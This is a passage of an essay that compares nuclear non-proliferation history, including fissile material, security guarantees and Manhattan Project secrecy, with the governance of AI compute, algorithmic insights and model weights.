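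Five countries had tested a weapon by the end of 1964. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting Israel. Kennedy's 1963 forecast described what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed, and governments agreed to a partial ban that August, so the forecast was not exactly wrong. Predictions about Iran did not come true either. Hymans recalls that in the 1990s most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and that officials then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015.

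Forecasts like these tend to count the countries that could build a bomb. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) instead groups countries by what they did. He finds that 31 explored the possibility, 17 of them launched a programme and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. Another summary of Bleek's paper says that 16 launched a programme, which makes little difference here.

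By the first count, 21 countries considered the bomb and never got it, and 14 of those decided against a programme before starting one. They never reached the stage where centrifuges could break down or ministers could bully the staff. Technical difficulty may still have influenced them, because a government that expects a project to take ten years and cost a fortune has a good reason not to begin.

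### Why governments held back

Some governments saw no threat that a bomb would protect them from. In an epigraph to *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016), Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, says that building one "would be stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. In another, from 1974, Pakistan's prime minister Bhutto says that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. Bhutto was probably bargaining for weapons, but he at least presented the bomb as one of several ways to be safe from India.

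A country with a dangerous neighbour may also forgo nuclear weapons if a nuclear-armed ally promises to defend it. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that the only states to have decided they need the bomb are very powerful ones and weak ones without a firm guarantee of protection. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a detailed study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that countries with a guarantee were significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

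This correlation would understate how well the promises worked if the United States gave them mainly to allies that were in danger, and therefore tempted to build a bomb, and would overstate it if they went mainly to countries that were already cautious.

A security guarantee does not always stop a country from building nuclear weapons. Narang (2014) points out that Britain and France built their own because they doubted the American promise. He says that Japan, Taiwan and South Korea did not pursue weapons, whereas Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, says that all three went some way towards them despite their guarantees. They disagree partly about what counts as pursuit, and none of the three countries ended up with a bomb. Whether to build weapons is still an open question in South Korea. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* says that President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility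 in 2023, prompted by North Korea's arsenal and by doubts about American protection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty may restrain its members by assuring each that its neighbours are not arming, and by making a secret programme a breach that others can punish. Its effect is hard to measure, because governments that had already decided against the bomb had the least to lose by signing. Civilian nuclear programmes may also encourage restraint. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* compares countries historically and finds that those with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, even though such programmes supply training and technology. It argues that this is because the programmes also create political obstacles to building a bomb.

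Outside pressure has had mixed results. American sanctions on Pakistan lasted only until the United States needed Pakistan as an ally, and sources disagree about the effect of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Hymans says the attack turned Saddam Hussein's vague interest into a determined weapons project. MacKenzie counts it among the reasons Iraq made slow progress, since it destroyed a likely source of plutonium and left only the harder uranium route. These accounts can both be true, as the attack may have strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb while delaying its efforts to build one.

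South Africa is the strongest evidence that political choice matters, because it had overcome every technical obstacle. By MacKenzie's dates, its program began in 1971 and had produced a weapon by 1979. It dismantled its weapons in the early 1990s, as the Cold War ended and white minority rule was coming to an end. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) argues that South Africa had many incentives to keep its weapons, just as Egypt had many incentives to build them, and that no single theory explains these decisions. The timing fits two explanations, that the outside threat had shrunk and that the government was unwilling to hand nuclear weapons to its successors.

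### Cases that tell the explanations apart

To judge whether material, skill or interest mattered, we need countries that had some of these and lacked others. If a country lacked all three, we can't tell which of them mattered.

| Case | Fissile material | Weapon knowledge | Political will | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Japan | Able to make it | Able to acquire it | No decision to build | No weapon |
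| South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes, then withdrawn | Built weapons, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan from 1982 | Reportedly enough for two bombs | Chinese design, skill still developing | Strong | A weapon, after some delay |
| Iraq to 1991 | Only reactor fuel under safeguards | Several unfinished designs | Strong | No weapon |
| Libya to 2003 | No | Incomplete design documents, little skill | Uneven | No weapon |

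According to the Hoover Institution, Germany, Japan and South Korea have for decades had the technology and resources to build nuclear weapons quickly. West Germany kept a plutonium option open in the 1960s before abandoning it. Safeguards make it harder for these countries to build a bomb secretly, but any of them could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build one openly. A lack of material therefore cannot explain why they have no weapons.

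Iraq and Libya had documents and wanted a bomb, but neither made the material for one. Both cases fit premise 3, but both countries were also short of skill. MacKenzie quotes a description of the lack of skilled people as Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel" and says that it held back uranium enrichment as well as weapon design. Neither case shows which shortage would have mattered more on its own. The table includes no country that had plenty of material, went on wanting a weapon and never managed to build one. If a lack of skill could stop a programme permanently, there should be at least one such country.

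Political restraint therefore seems to explain more of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and today's nine nuclear states than lack of fissile material does, and lack of tacit knowledge seems to explain the least. Premise 3 is too strong if it means that most countries without the bomb were unable to make fissile material. It is more accurate for the smaller group that tried hard to get the bomb, such as Iraq.

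But political choice and access to fissile material also interacted. Suppose that a government with a weapons programme has the same chance, q, of abandoning it each year, because a threat fades, an ally offers protection or a new leader takes over. If the bomb takes T years to build, the chance that the government is still trying by then is (1 − q)^T. The abandonment rates below are invented, but the build times of seven and 17 years are Hymans's two averages.

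| Chance of abandoning the programme each year | Bomb takes 1 year | Bomb takes 7 years | Bomb takes 17 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 98% | 87% | 71% |
| 10 per cent | 90% | 48% | 17% |

If a bomb took only a year to build, nearly every government that started would finish, even if its politics were changeable. If it took 17 years, a government with a one in ten chance of changing its mind each year would probably give up first. Slow production of material gives allies time to offer security guarantees and other governments time to apply pressure, but a government that never changes its mind will still get its bomb eventually.

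Control of material also depends on politics, as China's reported gift to Pakistan and American tolerance of the Pakistani plant showed. MacKenzie recommends considering skill, material and national interests together, and complains that public policy has concentrated on material because it is the most concrete of the three.

### Language models and the skill barrier

Technology has already removed some of the need for skill. MacKenzie uses the term "black boxing" for buying a machine that does what an expert once had to do by hand. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that at first worked only when a gifted technician did it. Laboratories now buy a standard machine to do it. Iraq bought computers, software and much specialised equipment, but its shortage of skilled people still held it back.

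Language models could reduce the need for skill further. They can find, translate and explain published material, which would save a newcomer some of the reading that the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had to do. They may also help with practical faults like the one that puzzled Iran's centrifuge engineers, if the answer is written down or can be worked out from what is. They cannot give a machinist practice with a difficult metal, and good advice would not have made Kamel's 45 days more realistic. Help with design would also save no time for a country still waiting for fissile material.

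How much difference a model makes is hard to measure. A written examination tests explicit knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that a team using the model could build anything. A better experiment would be to give two similar groups the same practical task and let only one use the model, but nobody could responsibly do this with a real weapon. Even a written test is difficult to run in the United States, because many of the correct answers are Restricted Data. A company would need the government's help to mark its own model's answers on weapon design, and the government would have good reason to keep the results secret.

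## Whether AI has a counterpart to fissile material

To govern AI, governments would have to control algorithmic insights and model weights, which are information, and compute, which depends on physical machines. Premise 4 implies that AI governance cannot count on the delay that fissile material provided, but this is only partly true because compute is not just information.

### Insights, chips and weights compared

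Algorithmic insights resemble weapon design information because nobody can count how many people know them, and another group may reach them independently, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did with a bomb design.

Compute is closer to fissile material. Only a factory can make more chips, and a government can count, seize or destroy them. Unused computing time also can't be saved for later.

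Model weights are expensive to produce, like highly enriched uranium, but as easy to copy as a drawing, so they match neither fissile material nor design knowledge. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

| | Is it costly to produce? | Can someone copy it? | Can anyone count it? | Does use consume it? |
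|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design information | Moderately | Yes, cheaply | No | No |
| Fissile material | Yes | No | Yes, with some error | Yes |
| Algorithmic insight | Sometimes, if it takes large experiments | Yes, cheaply | No | No |
| AI chips | Yes | No | Yes, if sellers and owners keep records | No, though they wear out and become outdated |
| Model weights | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, cheaply | No | No |

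Weights are also closer to a finished product than to a plan. Libya had most of a bomb design but still faced years of work on enrichment, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights needs only suitable chips and software to run it. In this respect, weights resemble highly enriched uranium, except that they can be sent electronically.

### The case for controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of lower or higher capability, much as a plant enriches uranium to a low or high level. Both processes are long and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them.

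The case for controlling compute rests on four properties. Large data centres are detectable because they hold thousands of chips and draw a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, which is much easier than keeping people from an idea. Computing power is measurable. And very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Because of this concentration, proponents think compute may even be easier to control than nuclear technology. They cite a count of six to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

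A government could also control these chips without interfering with most computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than one per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips overall.

They concede several limits to the comparison. Chips process data, so they are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. They aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth as much as GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released in 2023. A specialised model with dangerous uses could therefore escape controls aimed at large general ones. Most importantly, they see no nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which would let a person with moderate skill avoid the cost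 of training.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were at their recorded locations, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Officials would also confirm that old chips had been disposed of, so that nobody could declare a chip broken and then sell it.

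Manufacturers can also program controls into chips, which is impossible with uranium. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. It could also stop working unless it regularly received permission, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not to provide perfect security.

*Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, a narrower goal than its uranium comparison suggests. For the largest powers, it relies on deterrence, with each threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. It says companies could not plausibly protect model weights from the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. Premise 3 is about why so few states have the bomb, but even if chip controls worked as intended, AI could still spread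 to more states than nuclear weapons have.

Governments also count much less compute than they could. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A count of chips shows how much training an owner could do, much as a count of centrifuges shows how much uranium a plant could enrich, but not what training the owner has done.

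A tamper-resistant meter on each chip could record the chip's use. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that wide use would take another four years. Compute currently has no equivalent of the weighing and sampling that the IAEA uses in its material balance.

### The case against the comparison

In an AI Frontiers article against the nuclear model, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz contrast chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which they describe as scarce, specialised minerals that a few holders can withhold. A few companies now dominate chip production, but Kahn and Horowitz expect their lead to be temporary because Chinese firms have strong economic reasons to catch up.

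Kahn and Horowitz's description of fissile material doesn't match the nuclear record. Uranium ore turned out not to be scarce, and the hard part was building and running the plants that turn it into fissile material. Chips are similar because their raw materials are common but the factories that make them are rare, so compute is more like fissile material than Kahn and Horowitz allow.

But if the barrier in both cases is manufacturing, the spread of centrifuges to 14 countries, by Kemp's count, is a worrying precedent. Advanced chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. Barnett describes their production as among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and says new processes have taken decades to mature. He also thinks governments could track new chips far more easily than they could find chips already sold. Barnett and the two critics may disagree mainly about timing,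 since a lead can last for many years and still be temporary.

A more serious objection is that AI has many uses. Most countries lose very little by going without highly enriched uranium. A country that cannot buy AI chips may lose ground in medicine, business and ordinary software as well as in weapons, so it has more reason to smuggle chips or build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues likewise warn that export controls encourage target countries to develop a separate supply chain, which would leave the exporters with less influence. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models widely available, whereas hardly anyone sells weapons-grade uranium.

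Kahn and Horowitz also point out that the value of nuclear weapons is close to binary, since even one old, crude bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes it hard to decide how much compute is too much. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is tied to a definite event, the making of one bomb, but nothing comparable happens when a training run passes a particular number of calculations.

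A limit on capability may be easier to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Regulators would have to test models, because counting chips could not show whether a model had those skills.

Many writers on AI use nuclear history in ways that do not require the two technologies to be so alike. Some of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed use concepts such as deterrence to describe competition between states. Others draw on the history for mistakes to avoid. One lesson they draw from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 is that rivals will reject a proposal that seems to lock in one country's lead. The history also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority.

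Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful despite the differences, and that the differences can be instructive. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to the five-step argument, which predicts what will happen with AI from what happened with nuclear weapons. A difference in the thing to be controlled could make that prediction wrong.

### Training a model and running it

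According to Barnett, training a leading AI model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. He therefore thinks governments should try to prevent anyone from training dangerous models, because once such a model existed, they would have to monitor even small clusters, which he considers much harder.

Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights does not have to train the model but still needs chips to run it. The number of chips depends on the use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight chips can run one copy. A person seeking advice from the model would need eight chips, and an organisation running 1,000 copies at once would need 8,000. Real systems can serve many users from one copy, so the arithmetic is rarely this simple, but large operations still need more hardware.

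Limited access to compute can therefore restrict how widely someone uses a leaked model, even when it can't prevent all use. Whether that helps depends on the danger. Running a single copy might be enough to help a small group with a weapon, but a government that wanted to automate much of its military research would need a large supply of chips.

Computing capacity for running models seems to be scarce. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that demand for tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) appears to be growing much faster than supply.

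Training a model and running it are also becoming harder to separate. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that such techniques can reach leading capabilities without additional training, and so avoid a limit that applies only to training. Barnett replies that if dangerous results require much more computing, they may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. But the compute needed to run a model of a given capability also falls over time, so monitoring designed to detect today's heavy use could miss the same activity later.

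### A threshold that moves

The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at eight kilograms. Enriching uranium has become cheaper since the 1940s, but inspectors have not had to look for ever smaller amounts of it. In AI, better training methods keep reducing the compute a developer needs for a given capability.

Estimates vary on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a widely used 2024 estimate that it falls by a factor of about three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about six.

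Ho and colleagues began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, follows

C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of calculations in training, k measures how much capability rises with more calculation, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family. These models share a training method, so the differences between them should come mostly from compute.

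The average value of k was 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much, a developer can reach the same C with about one-sixth of the F, because the natural logarithm of F can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77.

This estimate is very uncertain. Only three model families had enough data, with four models in each, and their annual improvement factors were about four, five and 20. With statistical error included, the range is from one, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family with the highest figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, and lacked the data to test this.

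The table starts from Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips and holds chip type and training time constant.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Threefold | 100,000 | 33,333 | 11,111 | 3,704 |
| Sixfold | 100,000 | 16,667 | 2,778 | 463 |
| Fiftyfold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 40 | About 1 |

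After three years, a fixed capability needs 1/27 of the original compute if the requirement falls threefold each year, and 1/216 if it falls sixfold. Few people would expect such a rapid fall to continue until one chip was enough, so the bottom row is hardly a forecast. Barnett says that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if the fall did continue that far.

A legal threshold can lose its effect in the same way. The European Union places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A capability that now takes 10²⁶ calculations would drop below that line in about two years at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate. Regulators can lower the line, but then they have to watch more clusters, including smaller ones. Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points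 out that better chips and better methods together reduce the hardware a developer needs.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that compute largely determines what AI can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the force of an explosion. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between a model's compute and its test results. A correlation that strong can exist even while the compute needed to reach a given result falls. Training runs have also grown over the same period that methods have improved, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the improvement in results came from each.

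### The frontier's growing demand for compute

Sastry and colleagues accept that a given capability becomes cheaper over time, but reply that the most capable models need ever more compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. Between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute increased about 10,000-fold, and better methods added the equivalent of perhaps a further 80-fold increase. If developers still need such increases to stay ahead, a government that controls large numbers of chips can influence who builds the best models, even if it can't stop others from matching last year's models.

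Whether this is reassuring depends on the danger. In a contest between two militaries, having the better model may matter most, and compute could remain decisive. But a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen remains dangerous after a better one appears, so for dangers of that kind, the falling cost of a fixed capability matters more. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most capable models to prepare defences before weaker actors catch up, which would work only if defence against the particular danger is possible.

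The lead could also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that each increase in scale will improve models less, so developers with modest resources may end up with models close to the best. If so, controlling the largest clusters would matter less over time.

But chip controls might slow the decline in compute requirements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* notes that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, and that some of their experiments involve training large models. The Livermore physicists, by contrast, produced their nuclear weapon design without any fissile material. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI could automate much of the research on AI methods and make them improve faster than they do now.

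### How much time controls can buy

Sytsma models how a system of controls changes as the cost of acquiring an AI capability falls. At first only a few actors value the capability enough to pay for it. As the price drops, more actors do, including some that the controllers do not trust. Enforcement becomes harder because there are more actors to watch, and it may eventually cost more than governments can sustain. The controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

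A simpler calculation shows how a falling cost limits the value of a control. Suppose that the cost of a capability falls by a factor of g each year, and that an export control multiplies the cost by m. The higher cost then takes

log m / log g years

to fall back to the level where it would have been without the control. These invented examples use the two rates for compute as stand-ins for the fall in cost.

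| The control multiplies the cost by | Delay if cost falls threefold a year | Delay if cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 31 months |

Each further tenfold increase in cost adds the same delay, so even very strict controls cause a delay of only a few years. By contrast, plutonium production plants did not become three times cheaper every year.

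Buyers can wait even less time if a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025.

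The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same error affected Epoch AI's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. The post also mentions that test results could overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models may run them in a degraded form.

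These months do not measure how quickly an outsider with few chips could train a similar model, because the companies that publish weights may have large clusters of their own. Publishing weights resembles China's reported gift of uranium to Pakistan, in that the holder gives away something it could have kept. But Pakistan received a fixed amount of uranium that would be used up, whereas any number of people can download the same weights and keep using them. Export controls do not prevent a company from publishing weights if it obtained the chips used to train the model legally.

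Sytsma therefore recommends using the time gained from controls to protect against particular harms. Someone who wants to do damage with a model may also need things that may stay scarce after the model becomes cheap. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so existing safeguards would still matter even if every model were free to download. A cyberattack, however, may need little else besides computers and an internet connection.

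## What is lost when the controlled item can be copied

Chip controls can delay someone who wants to train a model, but they do much less to stop someone who copies a finished model and already has the chips to run it. Premise 5, that AI governance lacks the barrier that remained after nuclear design knowledge spread, is most plausible in this case. But guards, accountants, customs officers and inspectors each do a different job in controlling fissile material. Some of those jobs become impossible with a file of weights or an algorithmic insight, while others only become harder.

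### Noticing a theft and counting what is left

Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, so a later count can reveal the theft even if nobody saw it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner has to detect the copying itself, perhaps from a record of who opened the file or from an unusual amount of data leaving the network. A skilled intruder will try to avoid leaving either sign. An insight can leave in an employee's memory, and no inventory at Los Alamos would have shown that Klaus Fuchs was passing bomb design information to the Soviet Union.

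The material balance that safeguards inspectors use also depends on the fact that plutonium does not multiply in storage. The equivalent for files needs another term:

copies now = copies at the start + copies received − copies deleted + copies made.

Any number of unauthorised copies of a model can exist, and making one changes nothing that the owner can count. A developer can therefore know exactly how many copies it holds without knowing how many exist.

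Governments could count the people who understand an insight instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance the leading models, a group small enough to monitor. But it predicts that AI systems will do much of this research within several years, and they are far easier to copy and hide than researchers.

### Detecting production and intercepting transfers

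Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which outsiders can detect, but developing a better training method may not require one. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Clusters that small are effectively undetectable. However, some of the most important methods show their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret research group could probably find promising ideas unnoticed, but would be easier to detect once it tested them at scale.

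Interception depends on goods having to be physically shipped. Italian authorities could search the *BBC China* because centrifuge parts have to go by ship or plane. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that governments track shipments of fissile material and measure the quantity before and after each journey. But AI model weights can cross a border by cable, mixed in with ordinary internet traffic, or on a drive in someone's pocket.

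The best place to stop weights from spreading is therefore the point where they leave the developer's systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A leading open model is roughly one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. To take two hypothetical speeds, a thief could copy that much data out in a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, but would need more than nine days at ten million bits per second, which gives the developer much longer to notice. An insider with physical access might avoid the limit altogether. The limit also can't protect an insight, because a page of text would get through in a fraction of a second.

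### Recovering copies and verifying that they are gone

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons in Russia through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Each kilogram secured reduced the amount that could be stolen. Seizing a stolen file achieves much less, as Switzerland found with the Tinners' weapon plans, because other copies may exist. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "irreversibly proliferated" for public instructions that anyone can exploit indefinitely. The same is true of published model weights, and anyone who downloads them can also try to remove the developer's safeguards.

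Disarmament is harder still. When a government gives up its weapons, it can hand over the fissile material, and inspectors can compare the amount with its production records, though with some error. A developer can delete every copy of a dangerous model that inspectors know about, but inspectors cannot prove that no other copies remain.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore looks for ways to detect forbidden knowledge when someone uses it. Inspectors could review the code of large training runs for undisclosed methods. They could also test new models and investigate any that performed better than their declared chips and methods would explain. Another option is to make chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is the technology that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which has a poor record.

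The model tests work only if inspectors have access to the model, and the other checks work only on chips that inspectors already monitor. For secret projects, the paper relies more on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. It cites an American programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial wrongdoing. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, but no government has ever requested such a visit.

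### A stolen drum beside a stolen file

Suppose one thief steals a drum of highly enriched uranium from a plant and another copies the unreleased weights of a leading AI model.

| Stage | Drum of uranium | File of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The thief has to enter a guarded building | The thief can break in from another country or recruit an employee |
| Taking it | The drum is gone, and detectors at the gate may react to it | The file is still there, though the developer may notice data leaving |
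| Discovery | The next count shows a shortage | The developer may never find out |
| Transit | Police and border guards can search for it | The copy may arrive within hours |
| Preparation | The thief needs weapon builders and other parts, and perhaps further enrichment | The thief needs suitable chips, software and people who can run them |
| First use | Probably months or years later | Possibly within days, if the thief already has the chips |
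| After seizure | The thief no longer has the uranium | The thief may have other copies |

Defenders can act against someone who steals uranium at every stage before a weapon is first used. Once a thief has copied a model's weights out of the developer's network, defenders can do little except keep the thief from getting enough chips, and a government that already has a large data centre does not need to buy any.

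Copying also makes a theft harder to intercept. Suppose the police have a 90 per cent chance of stopping any one shipment. The uranium thief then has a 10 per cent chance of getting the drum through. If the other thief sends five copies by separate routes, and each faces the same odds independently, the police have a 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, chance of stopping all five. That leaves about a 41 per cent chance that at least one copy gets through, which is all the thief needs. The uranium thief could also split the load, but each part might then be too small for a weapon.

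The victim of a weights theft has one advantage in that it still has the model. If it learns of the theft, it can test the model to find out what the thief can now do, and perhaps use it to find and fix the software flaws the thief would exploit. Finding these flaws helps only if they can be fixed and people install the fixes in time.

After a model is stolen, the developer can no longer see how anyone uses the copy. Pan and Cheng (2025) make the same point in *Unleashing AI for Peace* about models that people run on their own hardware, where the developer cannot detect misuse, refuse a dangerous request or check what the user wants the model for. They conclude that an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough, and propose taxing AI developers according to how much each model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A developer could lower its tax by restricting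 access to the model or paying for work against proliferation.

Pan and Cheng also claim that leading models no longer require billion-dollar companies. This is doubtful, given how much compute the best models still use, but their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a finished model is cheap to run. A tax could influence a company deciding whether to publish its weights, but once a copy has escaped, the tax could only help pay for defences.

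### How long secrecy kept nuclear ideas in

If governments cannot recover a leaked idea, they can still try to delay the leak. Nuclear physicists disagreed from the start about whether to keep their results secret. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness that argues for much stricter security at AI companies, quotes an account of a meeting at which Leó Szilárd and his colleagues wanted to keep their fission results secret from the Nazis. Niels Bohr replied that physicists must never introduce secrecy into physics.

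Szilárd persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite was suitable for a reactor (Ord, 2022). German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it, and they never discovered the mistake. They relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. This is limited evidence that a secret short enough to fit in a sentence can be protected, because Soviet physicists published a similar result in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The Germans' inattention therefore mattered at least as much as Fermi's silence, and an AI company can't count on its rivals to overlook a useful paper.

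Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1940, Soviet scientists inferred that the United States was working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. An AI company that suddenly stopped discussing one line of research might give its competitors a similar hint.

Espionage did more damage than publication. Spies gave the Soviet project an estimated 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and he expects an AI project with security as strict as Los Alamos's to leak at a similar rate. He therefore rejects a plan, suggested by some people, in which the leading AI group first builds a very powerful system and then uses its lead to make the system safe. Its rivals would be close behind by then, so the safety research has to happen alongside development.

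Ord bases his estimate largely on one very successful spying effort. He accepts that the Soviet Union may have had unusual advantages, such as many communist sympathisers abroad, but guesses that spying will remain effective. The Manhattan Project was also easier to infiltrate than it might have been. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study posted on an online forum, notes that several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies and that the project could not be choosy about whom it hired in wartime. An AI project that screened its staff more carefully might do better, although it too would compete for a small number of experts.

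Leaks at the same rate would probably erase more of an AI developer's lead than of a nuclear power's. A rival's total delay is the time before the secret leaks plus the time needed to use it. Even with a detailed bomb plan, the Soviet Union needed almost four more years to test a bomb. If a rival steals a model's weights three months after training ends and can run them within a week, the developer's lead lasts little more than three months.

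An algorithmic insight falls in between, because the rival still has to train a model with it. In the formula used for the Soviet bomb, max(D, M) + A, stolen weights remove nearly all of the work in D and M, while a stolen insight only shortens it. But insights are harder to protect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes them as "small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure". It expects secrecy to delay a forbidden project at first, but not to give other governments continuing assurance that the project has not advanced. It adds that stolen secrets may be out of date and that a government that steals them has its own reasons to keep them from spreading further.

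### What secrecy did to decisions in Washington

General Groves defended secrecy as a way to gain time. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that secrecy can make it harder to use that time well, because it damages deliberation inside governments and trust between them. Most of their evidence comes from Groves's own conduct.

Groves believed the American monopoly would last many years. Szilárd and two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly soon. The project's secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely, and Groves could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents didn't know what he knew. He persuaded President Truman, who still expected a long monopoly in early 1946, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

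Military planners also did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, because the officials who controlled that information would not tell them. The planners' January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet cities called for 98 bombs and another 98 in reserve. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year.

Secrecy also made it harder to win support for an international agreement. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans surveyed did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. News of Soviet spying in February 1946 made the public less willing to cooperate, just as officials were drafting plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy may have added to the distrust between the American and Soviet governments. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to reject those plans, and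 it was spying on its allies at the time.

Some of this harm was avoidable. Officials could have told American planners how many bombs the country had without directly informing Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe's examples are mainly evidence against letting one official decide who may know what. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend consulting a wide range of people before extending secrecy, though they also mention that secret talks can help governments cooperate, as when President Nixon approached China. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is harsher, arguing that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding oversight by American politicians than about stopping spies.

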